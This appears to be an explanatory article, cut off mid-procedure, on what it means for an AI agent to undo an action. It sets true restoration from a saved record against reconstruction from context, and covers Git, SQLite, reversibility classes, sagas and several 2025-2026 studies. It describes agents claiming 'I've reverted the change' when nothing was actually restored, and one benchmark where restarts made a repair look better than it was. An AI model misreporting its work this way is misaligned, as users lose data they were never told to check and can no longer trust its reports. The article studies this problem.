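# When AI agents say they have undone an action: restoring an earlier state versus reconstructing it

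## What undoing an action means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to run commands, edit files, change database records and send messages. Sometimes it does the wrong thing, and its user tells it to undo it. The agent then replies that it has reverted the change.

When an agent gives that reply, it or the software around it may have restored a saved copy of the earlier state. Or the agent may have written something new that resembles the earlier state, based on whatever was still in its context. The reply can be the same either way, and the user may find out which one happened only when something turns out to be missing.

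### The agent, its tools and its context

The language model in an AI agent takes in text and produces text, so it can't open a file by itself. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model writes a structured request to use a tool, and a surrounding program, the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model. Each request is a tool call, such as "write these 60 lines to this file". Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Some engineers use "harness" only for the execution loop, but in the broad sense it means everything around the model, which runs the calls, sets permissions and keeps records.

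*UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, separates the message a tool call returns to the agent from the call's side effect on the outside world. The two may not match. If a remote service completes a change but the network drops the acknowledgement, the agent sees an error even though the change went through. An agent can also report success when nothing has changed. A flight-booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database. An undo also consists of tool calls, so an agent can say "I've restored the file" when the file on disk has not been restored.

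*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) draws a related distinction between an agent's epistemic state (its context and accumulated information) and the world state (whatever its actions have changed outside). Software can always roll back the epistemic state by cutting off the end of the conversation, but it can roll back the world state only in part, depending on the action. The rewind menu in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reflects this distinction. According to Anthropic, a user can restore the conversation alone, the code alone, or both. If the user restores only the conversation, a mistaken code change stays on the disk but no longer appears in the agent's context.

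The context window is the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at one time, including instructions, conversation and tool results. When it fills up during a long task, the harness or the model's provider shortens it. One method is compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes as replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary. Recent turns can stay word for word if the developer arranges it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a lighter method, which clears old tool results such as the contents of files the agent read earlier. Anthropic recommends this as one of the safest ways to save space, and asks why an agent would need to see an old raw result again. The agent might need it to undo a change. If it read a file, overwrote it and has no other copy, the old tool result may be the only surviving text of the file.

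### Commits and uncommitted work

Programmers guard against this sort of loss with version control software, usually Git, which keeps a history of a project's files. Each time a user makes a commit, Git records a snapshot of all the files. Between commits, a changed file is on the disk in a modified state. The user can stage it, which marks its current version for the next commit.

Git recovers committed work very reliably, even from deleted branches. Uncommitted work lacks this protection, and Git's *Undoing Things* warns that lost uncommitted changes are "likely never to be seen again". Staging a change does leave a copy in Git's database, but a lot of work is never staged. This is a problem for an agent's user because their most recent work is the most likely to be uncommitted, and it's often in the files the agent is editing.

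### The test of restoration

Call the condition of the affected files, data and settings just before the agent's action the prior state, $S_0$. The action turns it into $S_1$, and the undo turns $S_1$ into $S_2$:

$$S_0 \xrightarrow{\text{action}} S_1 \xrightarrow{\text{undo}} S_2$$

Comparing $S_2$ with $S_0$ requires a list of what to compare. This list is the state boundary, $B$. Write $S(b)$ for the value of item $b$ in state $S$, where an item might be the bytes of one file, its permissions, or the rows of a table. The undo passes the test of restoration if

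$$S_2(b) = S_0(b) \quad \text{for every } b \in B.$$

The test needs a boundary that specifies which parts of the state must match, because no two states of a running computer are identical. At a minimum, the clock has advanced and some log has grown. The choice of boundary can change the result. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested undo procedures on Git and on the database program SQLite. For Git they compared the branch tip, the staging area, the working files and the markers of any unfinished merge, and left out, among other things, Git's log of earlier branch positions. For SQLite they compared the logical structure and the rows, ignoring how the database file lays them out on disk. In one scenario they created a table with automatic numbering and then deleted it, which left behind an empty internal bookkeeping table that hadn't existed before. That table counts as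 a mismatch under their boundary, but the same undo would pass if the boundary included only the tables the user made.

Zhai and colleagues express the idea as a property of the action itself. An action $a$ is reversible if some inverse $a^{-1}$ exists such that doing $a$ and then $a^{-1}$ amounts to doing nothing:

$$\text{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \text{exec}(a) \equiv \text{id}.$$

Their example is creating a file, with deletion as the inverse. Deletion works because there was no file before. Overwriting is harder to undo. Two different files overwritten with the same text end up as the same $S_1$, so no procedure that looks only at $S_1$ can work out which file to restore. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for agents that share data, supplies the missing information by splitting every tool that writes into three parts. The first saves whatever the inverse will need, the second makes the change, and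 the third is a script that can reverse it. For a command that deletes a whole database, the first part copies the structure and all the rows.

Restoration returns to $S_0$ using a record of it, such as a snapshot (a copy saved before the action). Reconstruction produces a new version of $S_0$ from memory, context or inference, without a full record. A reconstruction can match $S_0$ through luck or care, and it then passes the equality test just as a restored copy does. But nobody can know that it matches unless something from $S_0$ survives to compare it with.

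After some actions, an agent can't restore the earlier state. It can't unsend an email, though it can send a correction, and it can cancel a booked ticket for a fee. Such steps are compensation, which offsets the first action without bringing back the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes by how reversible they are, from calls with no effect to irreversible ones.

The equality test also assumes that nothing else happens between the action and the undo. If a colleague edits the file in that interval, a perfect return to $S_0$ deletes the colleague's edit. Waghmare and Sufi tried this with four small text files. Restoring the whole saved file recovered the starting bytes and erased the later edit every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved version with both sets of changes, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate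 paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

### Checking a file with a hash

Reading two long files side by side is slow, and some differences are invisible, so a harness can compare hashes instead. A hash is a short string that a fixed formula computes from the bytes of a file. According to the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, changing a single bit gives a completely different result. If a file's hash is the same before the action and after the undo, its bytes are, for practical purposes, the same too. A mismatch shows that something differs, but not what differs or whether it matters.

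Git works this way internally. It puts a short header (the word "blob", the length and a null byte) in front of a file's content, computes a 40-character hash of both together, and stores the content under that hash. Git keeps the file's name and mode in a separate record, so they don't affect the hash. A matching content hash therefore doesn't show that the permissions match, and if the boundary includes them, they have to be compared separately.

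A hash can confirm that a file was restored but can't be used to restore it, since 40 characters don't contain the file. Someone also has to compute the hash before the action, because a hash that the harness first takes after the overwrite describes $S_1$.

### A settings file and four ways back

Suppose a project on a Linux machine contains a settings file. The version in yesterday's commit has 40 lines. This morning the user added 12 more and hasn't staged or committed them. The file has Windows-style line endings, and only its owner can read it. The agent, asked to tidy up the project, replaces the file with its own version, which every account on the machine can read. The user tells it to undo that. The boundary is the file's bytes and permissions, so $S_0$ is the 52-line file with Windows-style line endings, readable only by its owner.

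| Route | Yesterday's 40 lines | This morning's 12 lines | Line endings | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy back a snapshot | Match | Match | Match | Match if the snapshot includes them |
| Check out yesterday's commit | Match as text | Missing | May differ | Differ |
| Retype from the conversation | Match if the full text is still in context and the copying is accurate | Same condition | Probably differ | Differ unless the agent resets them |
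| Write a new file that passes the tests | Only what the tests cover | Only what the tests cover | Match by chance | Match by chance |

Copying back a snapshot is restoration, provided that the snapshot exists and dates from the right moment. A copy from before the user started typing would lack the 12 lines. Claude Code saves the state of files before each user prompt, but according to Anthropic it doesn't track some changes, including those the agent makes through shell commands and most edits by subagents (helper agents that take on part of the task). If the agent had overwritten the settings file with a shell command, there might be no snapshot to copy. Restoring also skips certain linked files, for which Anthropic advises the user to edit the file or "ask Claude to reverse the edit". Reversing the edit this way may well be reconstruction.

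Checking out yesterday's commit also uses a real record, but of a different state from the one the agent changed. It brings back all 40 old lines but not the 12 new ones, and it deletes any of the 12 that the agent's version had kept. Git will then report that the file has no changes. That is a sign of the loss, though it looks like success, because Git would have listed the file as modified before the agent touched it.

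The smaller mismatches come from how Git stores files. GitHub's *Configuring Git to handle line endings* describes line endings as invisible characters that differ between operating systems. Linux uses one byte (LF) and Windows uses two (CRLF). Depending on the project's configuration, Git converts text files to LF when it stores them and may write them back with either ending. A checkout on this Linux machine could therefore turn every CRLF into LF. The text would look identical, but every line would be one byte shorter and a hash of the file on disk would change. Git might report no difference, since it compares the converted forms. Permissions can also change, because Git has only three modes for files: normal, executable and symbolic link. It can't record that only the owner may read a file, so the rewritten file typically gets the machine's default permissions, which on many systems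 let other accounts read it.

Retyping a file from the conversation is reconstruction. If the agent read all 52 lines this morning and that result is still in its context, it has a good source, perhaps the only one left that contains the 12 lines, though it may make mistakes when copying a long text. If compaction has reduced the result to "the settings file defines the database connection and some timeouts", the agent will have to guess the values. Even when the full text is available, a tool that displays a file as plain text may not show which line endings it uses, and the text doesn't include the file's read permissions.

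A new file that passes the tests might share little with the old one. If the tests check only that the program starts and connects to its database, they will pass whether the timeout is 30 seconds or 45, and even if comments and untested settings are missing. The undo still fails under the declared boundary. It would succeed if the boundary required only that the program behave as it did in the ways the tests check, which might satisfy a user who only wanted the program running again.

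Two disagreements follow from this. The first is whether "undo" should mean only an exact return to the prior state, or also a substitute that serves the user's purpose. The second is who should provide it. The agent could have saved a copy before it overwrote the file, and developers could train models to do that and to clean up after themselves. Or the harness could save a copy every time, regardless of what the model does.

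## The case for counting only exact restoration as undo

Under the strict definition of "undo", an agent has undone an action only if it has restored the prior state from a record of that state. A substitute for that state may be useful, but it should be called something else.

Waghmare and Sufi give the most detailed conditions for exact restoration. They start from permissions, arguing that an agent's permission to call a tool does not show whether anyone can correct its mistakes. In their view, having an undo command is not a good enough reason to let an agent act alone.

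### What exact restoration requires

As they define it, exact restoration needs three things:

- a full record of the prior state, either in a version history that the agent can reach or in a snapshot from before the call
- the authority to write that state back, which whoever performs the undo must already have, without another person stepping in
- no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the changed state

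Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Suppose an agent removes a colleague from a shared folder. The audit log has a full record of the permissions the colleague had, but the agent can't restore them if only an administrator can grant them. Or suppose the agent pastes a table of salaries into a public web page and removes it two minutes later. The agent can restore the old version from the page's history, but somebody may have copied the table in the meantime.

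The strict view requires a record, so it also rules out a reconstruction that passes the equality test only by luck. Whether an agent can say it has undone an action therefore depends on its basis for the claim as well as on the resulting file.

Zhai and colleagues use a looser notion. They sort actions into idempotent (meaning they change nothing), reversible, compensable and irreversible. They count an action as reversible if it has an exact inverse, regardless of who may run the inverse or who saw the result. One of their examples is setting and unsetting a flag. If the flag makes a draft article public, the pair is still reversible on a plain reading of their test. Waghmare and Sufi would disagree, because people may have read the article.

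### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi turn these conditions into five Reversibility Classes, R0 to R4. The table below gives everyday examples, and its last column shows how many tools in a registry they compiled fall into each class.

| Class | How to recover | Example | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Looking up a train time | Act alone | 333 (62.1%) |
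| R1, restorable | Exact return to the prior state | Editing a private document that keeps its full version history | Act, then tell the user | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, to a state the user accepts as equivalent | Booking a hotel room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within a budget the user has approved | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access to a shared account | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
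| R4, irreversible | No way back | Emailing a contract to a client | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

The agent may take an action labeled R4, such as sending the contract, only if the user tells it to.

If a call has several effects, it takes the class of the worst one. An unclassified tool counts as R4 unless trusted metadata from its maker supports a lower class. Classification also depends on the details of the call. A database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can also invoke functions that change things, so the first word alone isn't enough to classify it as R0.

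A snapshot can move a call into R1 if the software confirms that the snapshot exists before the call runs. For example, overwriting a private file with no version history is R4, since the old content will be lost. The overwrite becomes R1 if the harness first saves a copy, confirms it and logs its location. If the copy fails because the disk is full, the call stays in R4 and the agent has to ask. Waghmare and Sufi tested failed snapshots with four small files under three recovery policies. In all 12 runs, the call fell back to R4 and the edit didn't go through. The snapshot covers only the file, so it doesn't change the call's class if the call also triggers a payment or an email.

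*CoAgent* also saves the prior state before each write. The developers mark tools for external mail and payments as unrecoverable, and the software holds calls to those tools until every agent earlier in the running order has finished.

### Why so few tools are restorable

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Most of the tools only read data. Of the 203 that change something, 31 (15%) are in R1 and 115 (57%) are in R4.

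The labels describe the tools as they ship, judged by their broadest effect and with no extra snapshot. They suggest that an agent using off-the-shelf tools under those conditions should seldom expect to restore a state exactly. For example, the general write command for SQLite is in R4. The tool commits each change before it returns, so a later rollback command has nothing to roll back. But when Waghmare and Sufi saved the old values first, a reverse update restored them in both of their test databases.

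*CoAgent* reports similar evidence from a live server cluster. Over 71 maintenance tasks, a tool-building agent produced 12 tools that change the cluster, all with an executable reverse script. A script can run and still leave differences, so these aren't 12 more cases of R1. But they suggest that the low R1 count partly reflects how seldom tool makers save the prior state. Saving it would not help with the tools that are in R4 because they disclose something.

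A user can't easily tell a tool's class from the standard metadata. MCP lets a tool's maker flag it as read-only, destructive, or open-world (meaning that it deals with outside systems), but has no flag for whether the user can get the old state back. Waghmare and Sufi used the flags to assign classes to 481 tools, and 118 of those classes differed from the registry's. Of the 28 tools in this comparison that the registry classed as R1, they assigned only 7 to R1 and 16 to R4.

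### Two undo commands that leave something behind

Waghmare and Sufi found that dropping (deleting) an ordinary SQLite table restored everything they measured, but dropping a self-numbering table left an internal table behind. The self-numbering table used the AUTOINCREMENT setting, which ensures that a new row never gets the number of a deleted one. SQLite therefore has to record the highest number ever used, which it does in the internal table, sqlite_sequence. SQLite's documentation explains that this table is created along with the first AUTOINCREMENT table in a database. Dropping the user's table also removes its entry from sqlite_sequence, but SQLite keeps sqlite_sequence itself forever, and no command can drop it.

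Dropping a table here doesn't exactly reverse creating it, although the two look like perfect opposites, much like creating and deleting a file. Most users will never notice what is left over. The registry puts table creation in R2, which allows a limited difference that the user accepts.

The sqlite_sequence table is left over because the agent used an inverse command instead of a saved copy. In rollback-journal mode, SQLite saves the original content of each page of the database file before changing it. A rollback writes those pages back, which would return the database to a state without the table. But this works only until the transaction (a group of changes that take effect together) commits. After that, the agent has only the inverse command unless someone has made a separate snapshot.

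The Git experiment starts halfway through a merge, when a user has combined two branches but hasn't committed the result. During this time Git keeps a few small markers, including MERGE_HEAD, which records the commits coming in, according to Git's documentation. If an agent commits at this point, Git completes the merge and removes the markers. The documented way to undo the commit is a soft reset, which moves the branch back and leaves the working files and the staging area unchanged. When Waghmare and Sufi ran this sequence on two test repositories, the branch, the staging area and the files all matched the state before the commit, but the merge markers were missing.

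A user who looks through the files will see nothing wrong, but Git no longer has any record that a merge was under way. If the user commits again, Git makes an ordinary commit, and the project's history doesn't show that the other branch was merged. The next time someone merges that branch, they may have to resolve the same conflicts again. The registry had labelled the commit tool R1. That label should have been limited to ordinary commits, for which the soft reset did restore everything measured.

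Partly staged files have a similar problem. Suppose a user stages one version of a file and keeps editing it, and then the agent unstages the file. Staging it again picks up the newer version instead of the one the user had chosen.

Whether these undos are exact depends on the state boundary, meaning which parts of the state have to match. The soft reset is exact if the boundary contains the branch, the staging area and the files, but not if it also contains the merge markers. If the boundary for SQLite were the raw bytes of the database file, even dropping an ordinary table would not be an exact undo, because SQLite keeps a change counter in the file. Anyone who claims an exact undo therefore has to declare the boundary before the action, because otherwise they could leave out whatever wasn't restored.

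Recovery can also depend on the user's software, so one label for "close tab" can't be right in every case. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs containing half-written text. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in full in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not at all in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. When the page had saved only the first edit, Safari restored that earlier draft, which a hurried user could easily mistake for the whole message.

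### Why "reverted" might need to be a guarantee

The argument for a strict definition of "undo" starts with the user who reads "I've reverted the change" and so has little reason to open the file and check it, even though checking would be easiest then. If the agent actually rewrote the file and left something out, the user may not find out until a week later. By then the snapshot may have expired, the conversation may be gone, and other people may have built on the new version.

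Under a strict convention, the agent could still rewrite the file, but it would have to say so. If it wrote, "I had no copy, so I rewrote the file from what I had; please check the timeouts," the user would know to check the file and where to look.

The premise that people stop checking is plausible, but Waghmare and Sufi didn't study users, so they didn't measure it. Some software, though, drops checks by design. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a harness from Amazon that lets an agent use a tool without review if the harness can undo the effects or a human has limited the tool's reach in advance. In such a system, if an action is wrongly labeled "reversible", the human can lose the chance to object.

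Eisenach and colleagues therefore ask for a proof. They wrote the harness in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. To back a claim that a class of effects is reversible, the developer has to prove that for every operation $o$ and every state $s$,

$$\text{apply}(o, s) = s' \;\Rightarrow\; \text{apply}(o^{-1}, s') = s.$$

If an operation succeeds and leads from $s$ to $s'$, its reverse must lead from $s'$ back to exactly $s$. A developer may describe a tool as less undoable than its effects allow, but the harness won't start if any tool is described as more undoable than its effects allow.

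For file edits, the harness stores the old bytes in Git's database before each write. The proof that undo restores those bytes assumes that Git returns what it stored, and it holds only until Git's routine clean-up deletes the saved copy. It covers only the bytes that the edit replaced, not anything that has left the machine, such as a commit that the agent has already pushed to a remote server. Users need to know these limits, even though the guarantee is mathematical.

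### How solid the classification is

Waghmare and Sufi drafted and audited their registry with AI help. Sufi alone then checked a sample of 150 tools, which included every R1 and R2 entry. Two tools got no rating for lack of evidence. Sufi rated the first nine of the other 148 interactively, with explanations, and approved AI-suggested ratings for the remaining 139 in batches. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher (harder to undo) and 6 were lower.

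The headline match of 51% is hard to interpret, because R1 and R2 tools make up a much larger share of the sample than of the registry. Weighting each class by its size in the registry raises the match to about 74%. But the agreement is mostly at the two ends of the scale. For tools that the registry puts in R0 or R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched, compared with 17 of 80 for R1, R2 and R3. The disagreement is worst for R1, where Sufi kept 1 of the 31 labels and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4.

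These differences matter for the strict view because R1 is the class that defines exact restoration. Waghmare and Sufi attribute them partly to assumptions about two of their three conditions, who might have observed the change and who can reverse it. For example, an edit to a shared document might send an automatic notification to ten people. Their specification classifies the edit by whether the document itself is recoverable and ignores the incidental notification, but a reviewer who thinks the notification let an outsider see the changed state will choose a higher class. People who apply the conditions still need rules for cases like this. Since one coauthor approved most of the ratings from AI suggestions, the figures don't measure how often independent reviewers would agree.

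The recovery experiments are also small, with 16 Git and SQLite scenarios and two synthetic test cases for each. The scenarios were picked to test particular claims, so they can't show how often undo fails in real use. They are better evidence that a common undo command can leave something behind, because a single counterexample refutes the claim that it never does. Restoring the exact earlier state can also do damage, as the colleague's erased edit showed.

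Waghmare and Sufi found little evidence that fine-grained classes let agents do restorable work with fewer interruptions to the user. They studied 1,209 recorded attack-free runs by agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. Their policy would have paused to ask 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a crude rule that separates reading from writing. Simulating snapshots for the file edits that qualified saved one interruption. In these tasks, the agents took hardly any actions that were restorable in the strict sense and would otherwise have warranted a pause.

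### Scoring reversibility by degree

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, treat reversibility as a matter of degree. Their system sits in front of a customer-service agent and, before each call that changes something, searches for a sequence of calls that could reverse it. The search relies on a hand-written list of how the tools relate to one another. Each reversing step $u$ gets a score $\phi(u)$ between 0 and 1:

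- An exact inverse scores $w$, the list author's confidence in the entry.
- A change that the same tool can undo under some condition scores $w$ if the condition holds, and otherwise 0.
- A compensating step scores $w(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$, where $w_{\text{loss}}$ stands for a named cost such as a cancellation fee.
- If the original call uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system, the score is 0.

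The weakest step decides the score of the whole sequence $\pi$:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

The system blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence, or if the score is below 0.80. Suppose a change needs two reversing steps: an exact inverse, which scores 1, and a cancellation with $w = 0.95$ and $w_{\text{loss}} = 0.10$, which scores 0.855. The sequence scores 0.855, so the call goes ahead even though the customer would lose the fee.

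A strict classifier would put that call in R2. This is common in POLAR, where 316 of the 979 reversing sequences that passed the threshold (32%) had a score that came from compensation. No tool in the airline tasks exactly reverses another, because rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number. The score is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to let a call through, but a poor one for telling the user "this can be undone", since 0.855 could stand for a fee, a changed reservation number or an entry in an audit trail. The user would also need to know which of these to expect.

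The test results give limited support for the search itself. Kang and colleagues ran six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks, and task-completion scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two, which were the strongest models, got worse on airline tasks, and one of them fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on retail tasks. In retail, the calls that POLAR blocked most often included returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which the customer may have asked for.

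In one test on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses. These tasks have none, so the system blocked nearly every change. The gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system, so the benefit may come from making a weak agent more cautious rather than from finding ways to reverse its actions. Kang and colleagues also never ran the reversing sequences that the search found during the evaluation. A score of 1 means that whoever wrote the list was fully confident in an inverse, and someone equally confident in a soft reset would have missed the merge markers.

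## The case for accepting a substitute for the earlier state

Many actions have no exact inverse, so an agent could never undo them if undoing required exact restoration. Even when exact restoration is possible, it can destroy what other people have done in the meantime. These are the main reasons for a looser definition, under which an undo succeeds if it produces a state that the people involved would accept in place of the old one.

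Database researchers worked with this idea decades before language-model agents existed. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, used the term "real" for actions that nobody can undo, such as dispensing cash from a machine. Gray illustrated this with the myth of Theseus, who could follow a string back out of the Labyrinth but could not undo killing the Minotaur.

Gray pointed out that after a transaction commits, only another transaction can change its effects. If an employer underpays someone, the remedy is a second payment. Bookkeepers traditionally follow the same rule. They never alter the books, and when they find an error, they mark it and add a compensating entry. This corrects the balance without returning the books to their earlier state, and an auditor would be concerned if the error had been erased.

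### Sagas and a three-step booking

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) applied compensation to long transactions, which hold on to database resources and delay shorter ones. It proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that other transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either all the steps complete or compensating transactions amend the effects of the completed ones.

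Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply sagas to language-model agents. They pair each step $T_i$ with a compensating step $C_i$. If step $T_j$ fails, the software runs the compensating steps for the completed ones in reverse:

$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_{j-1}, \; C_{j-1}, \ldots, C_2, C_1.$$

Suppose an agent is booking a trip for a traveler who has $2,000 in the bank. The airline charges $50 to cancel and the hotel charges nothing.

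| Step | What happens | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| $T_1$ | The agent books a flight for $600 | $1,400 |
| $T_2$ | The agent books a hotel for $400 | $1,000 |
| $T_3$ | The train is full, so the booking fails | $1,000 |
| $C_2$ | The agent cancels the hotel and gets $400 back | $1,400 |
| $C_1$ | The agent cancels the flight and gets $550 back | $1,950 |

The traveler ends up with no bookings and $50 less than before, which is probably as close to the earlier state as anyone could get.

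Undoing steps in reverse order matters when a later step relies on an earlier one. If an agent creates a folder and then puts a file in it, the agent has to remove the file before it can remove the empty folder.

Suppose the traveler's salary of $1,500 arrives while the agent is trying to book the train. The refunds still work, and the balance ends at $3,450. If the software instead restored the saved balance of $2,000, it would erase the salary. *The Saga Pattern*, a programming tutorial, recommends saving a value such as an account balance and restoring it later, because this is often the easier way to compensate. That is safe only if nothing else has changed the balance since it was saved. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* warns that a compensating transaction "might not be able to simply replace the current state".

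Sagas also have drawbacks. Other people can see and act on the half-finished trip, so the hotel may have turned away another guest before the agent canceled the room. The software also has to know which steps succeeded. If the train booking had gone through but its confirmation had been lost, the agent would have canceled the hotel and the flight and left the traveler with a train ticket. *UndoBench* covers this kind of fault.

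Compensation can include exact restoration. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, who modeled compensating transactions in databases, described a range from traditional undo to steps designed for a particular application. On their account, the strict definition covers only traditional undo.

### Keeping the record outside the model

A language model can lose track of earlier steps in a long task, so SagaLLM stores the list of things to compensate for outside the model. For each operation, it logs the inputs, outputs, the model's reasons and the compensating action. It also records which operations depend on which, so it can determine what else to cancel after a failure. In the main example, a traveler wants to make a round trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000. If one of the five bookings fails, the software cancels bookings according to set policies, and the model replans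 only the affected part of the trip.

One of Chang and Geng's tests shows why the log matters. The task was to get several friends to a wedding. In the original schedule, Pat reached the airport by 12:40 p.m. to collect two of them. At 1:00 the models got an alert about a traffic accident. DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025, produced a new plan in which Pat set out for the airport at 1:05, as if the first drive had never happened. An agent that made this mistake with bookings could cancel the wrong ones or miss some that it should have cancelled.

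Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM handled the alert correctly. But they tested it on only four planning problems, compared it with four models from that period, and made no real bookings. The tests support keeping a log outside the model, but they don't measure how well the cancellations put things right.

Kang and colleagues tried a simplified saga-style system on the same customer-service tasks they used for POLAR. Average scores rose in 7 of the 18 combinations of model and task type, four of them on airline tasks. On retail tasks, the two strongest models' scores fell by about half. The system was their own adaptation, so these results don't show how SagaLLM itself would have done.

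### Exact undo with a looser test of success

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a group of agents that repair failures in cloud systems. A detection agent notices the failure, a diagnosis agent looks for the cause, and a mitigation agent tries a repair of up to 20 commands. If the repair makes things worse, an undo agent reverses it. The software decides this with a severity score:

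$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|.$$

Here $A$ is the set of active alerts, $V$ the set of broken service agreements, $L$ the set of unhealthy machines, and the weights $w$ determine how much each counts. The repair stays if the system hasn't crashed and the score is no higher than before. In one example, a repair with a faulty software image raises the score from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

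During the repair, STRATUS keeps a stack of the earlier states of the components it changes. The undo agent mechanically restores these states one by one, starting with the latest. STRATUS blocks actions it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

This undo is meant to restore the earlier state exactly, and the results suggest that doing so helps. Using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems with undo. It solved 3 when Chen and colleagues let it retry from wherever the last attempt had ended, without undoing anything, and 2 when they allowed only one attempt. The sample is small, but a failed repair seems to be a bad starting point for the next one.

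The guarantee depends on the undo being exact and on only one of the system's agents making changes at a time. Chen and colleagues concede that some operations, such as interactions with outside systems, may need compensation instead. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, gives benchmark results for STRATUS and production results for other repair agents. The operators that built the agents reported all of these results.

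STRATUS accepts a substitute when it keeps a repair, because the severity score measures the system's health, not whether it matches an earlier state. In eight problems on a second benchmark, STRATUS relied on restarting failed pods (small groups of running programs). The restarted pods did the same job as the old ones and were as good for a customer, but the benchmark's fault-injecting software no longer recognized them, so the faults went away. This made the repair look better than it was. Chen and colleagues note that a restart might not fix a persistent fault, such as a wrong setting.

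### Changing a plan that is already under way

Zhai and colleagues study users who change their minds while an agent is working. They sort actions into four classes, which determine how serious the consequences of the change will be.

| Class | Example | Cost if the action conflicts with the new request |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Creating a file | Running the inverse, usually cheap |
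| Compensable | Sending an email that needs a correction | Some cost that no method can avoid |
| Irreversible | Settling a payment | The agent can't fully meet the new request |

The name "idempotent" is a little misleading. Zhai and colleagues' formula requires only that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a flag fits that formula even though it changes the world. The zero cost follows from their verbal definition, which requires that the action not change the world.

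The drawbacks follow from the definitions, so a more capable model can't remove them. Tool makers can reduce them by adding a way to cancel, and workflow designers can put irreversible steps last.

When the user revises the request, Zhai and colleagues' algorithm looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It reverses or compensates for the actions from that point on, cuts the agent's context back to just before the conflict, and has the agent replan. As printed, the algorithm processes those actions in their original order, which would fail in the folder example above.

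Cutting back the agent's context restores it exactly, but the world may not have returned to the same point. Suppose the agent has invited 30 guests to an indoor dinner and the user now wants an outdoor barbecue. After the rollback, the invitation is no longer in the agent's context, but the guests have received both the invitation and a correction. An agent that planned from its context alone might send them a third message written as if it were the first. The algorithm therefore also gives the planner the current state of the world.

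Zhai and colleagues tested this on simulated tools, in 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5. Partial rollback averaged 3.07, and undoing everything and starting again averaged 3.17, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But partial rollback discarded only 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again.

Carrying on with no rollback scored 2.78 on average. It worked about as well as partial rollback when the user only added something (3.63 against 3.60), but much worse when the user narrowed the request (1.92 against 2.72). In these tasks, the agent had to deal with the conflicting action but gained little from a full rollback. A model did the judging, so the scores don't show whether real guests would be happy with a correction.

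### Undoing an edit after someone else's work

The best evidence that an exact return can do harm comes from Waghmare and Sufi, whose tests included a situation where restoring a saved file erased a colleague's edit. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit in four situations, using four files with different character sets and line endings, for a total of 48 observations. The table shows three of the situations, leaving out failed snapshots. All four files gave the same result in every cell shown.

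| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original bytes return | Original bytes return | Original bytes return |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops, leaving both edits | Removes the agent's edit, keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops, leaving both edits | Stops, leaving both edits |

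When the software stops, the colleague's work is safe, but the agent's mistake is still in the file and a person has to correct it.

A three-way merge can often do better because it works out who changed what. For an undo, it needs the saved version from before the agent's edit, the version the agent left, and the current version. Take a file with two settings in separate paragraphs:

| Setting | Saved version | Agent's version | Current version | Merged result |
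|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 30 | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| Contact | Ana | Ana | Ben | Ben |

1. Compare the agent's version with the saved version. The difference is what has to change to remove the agent's edit, so the timeout goes from 45 to 30.
2. Compare the agent's version with the current version. The difference is the colleague's work, which changed the contact from Ana to Ben.
3. Go through the file. Where only one comparison found a change, make that change. Where neither did, keep the text as it is.
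4. If both comparisons found changes to the same line and the changes differ, stop and report a conflict.

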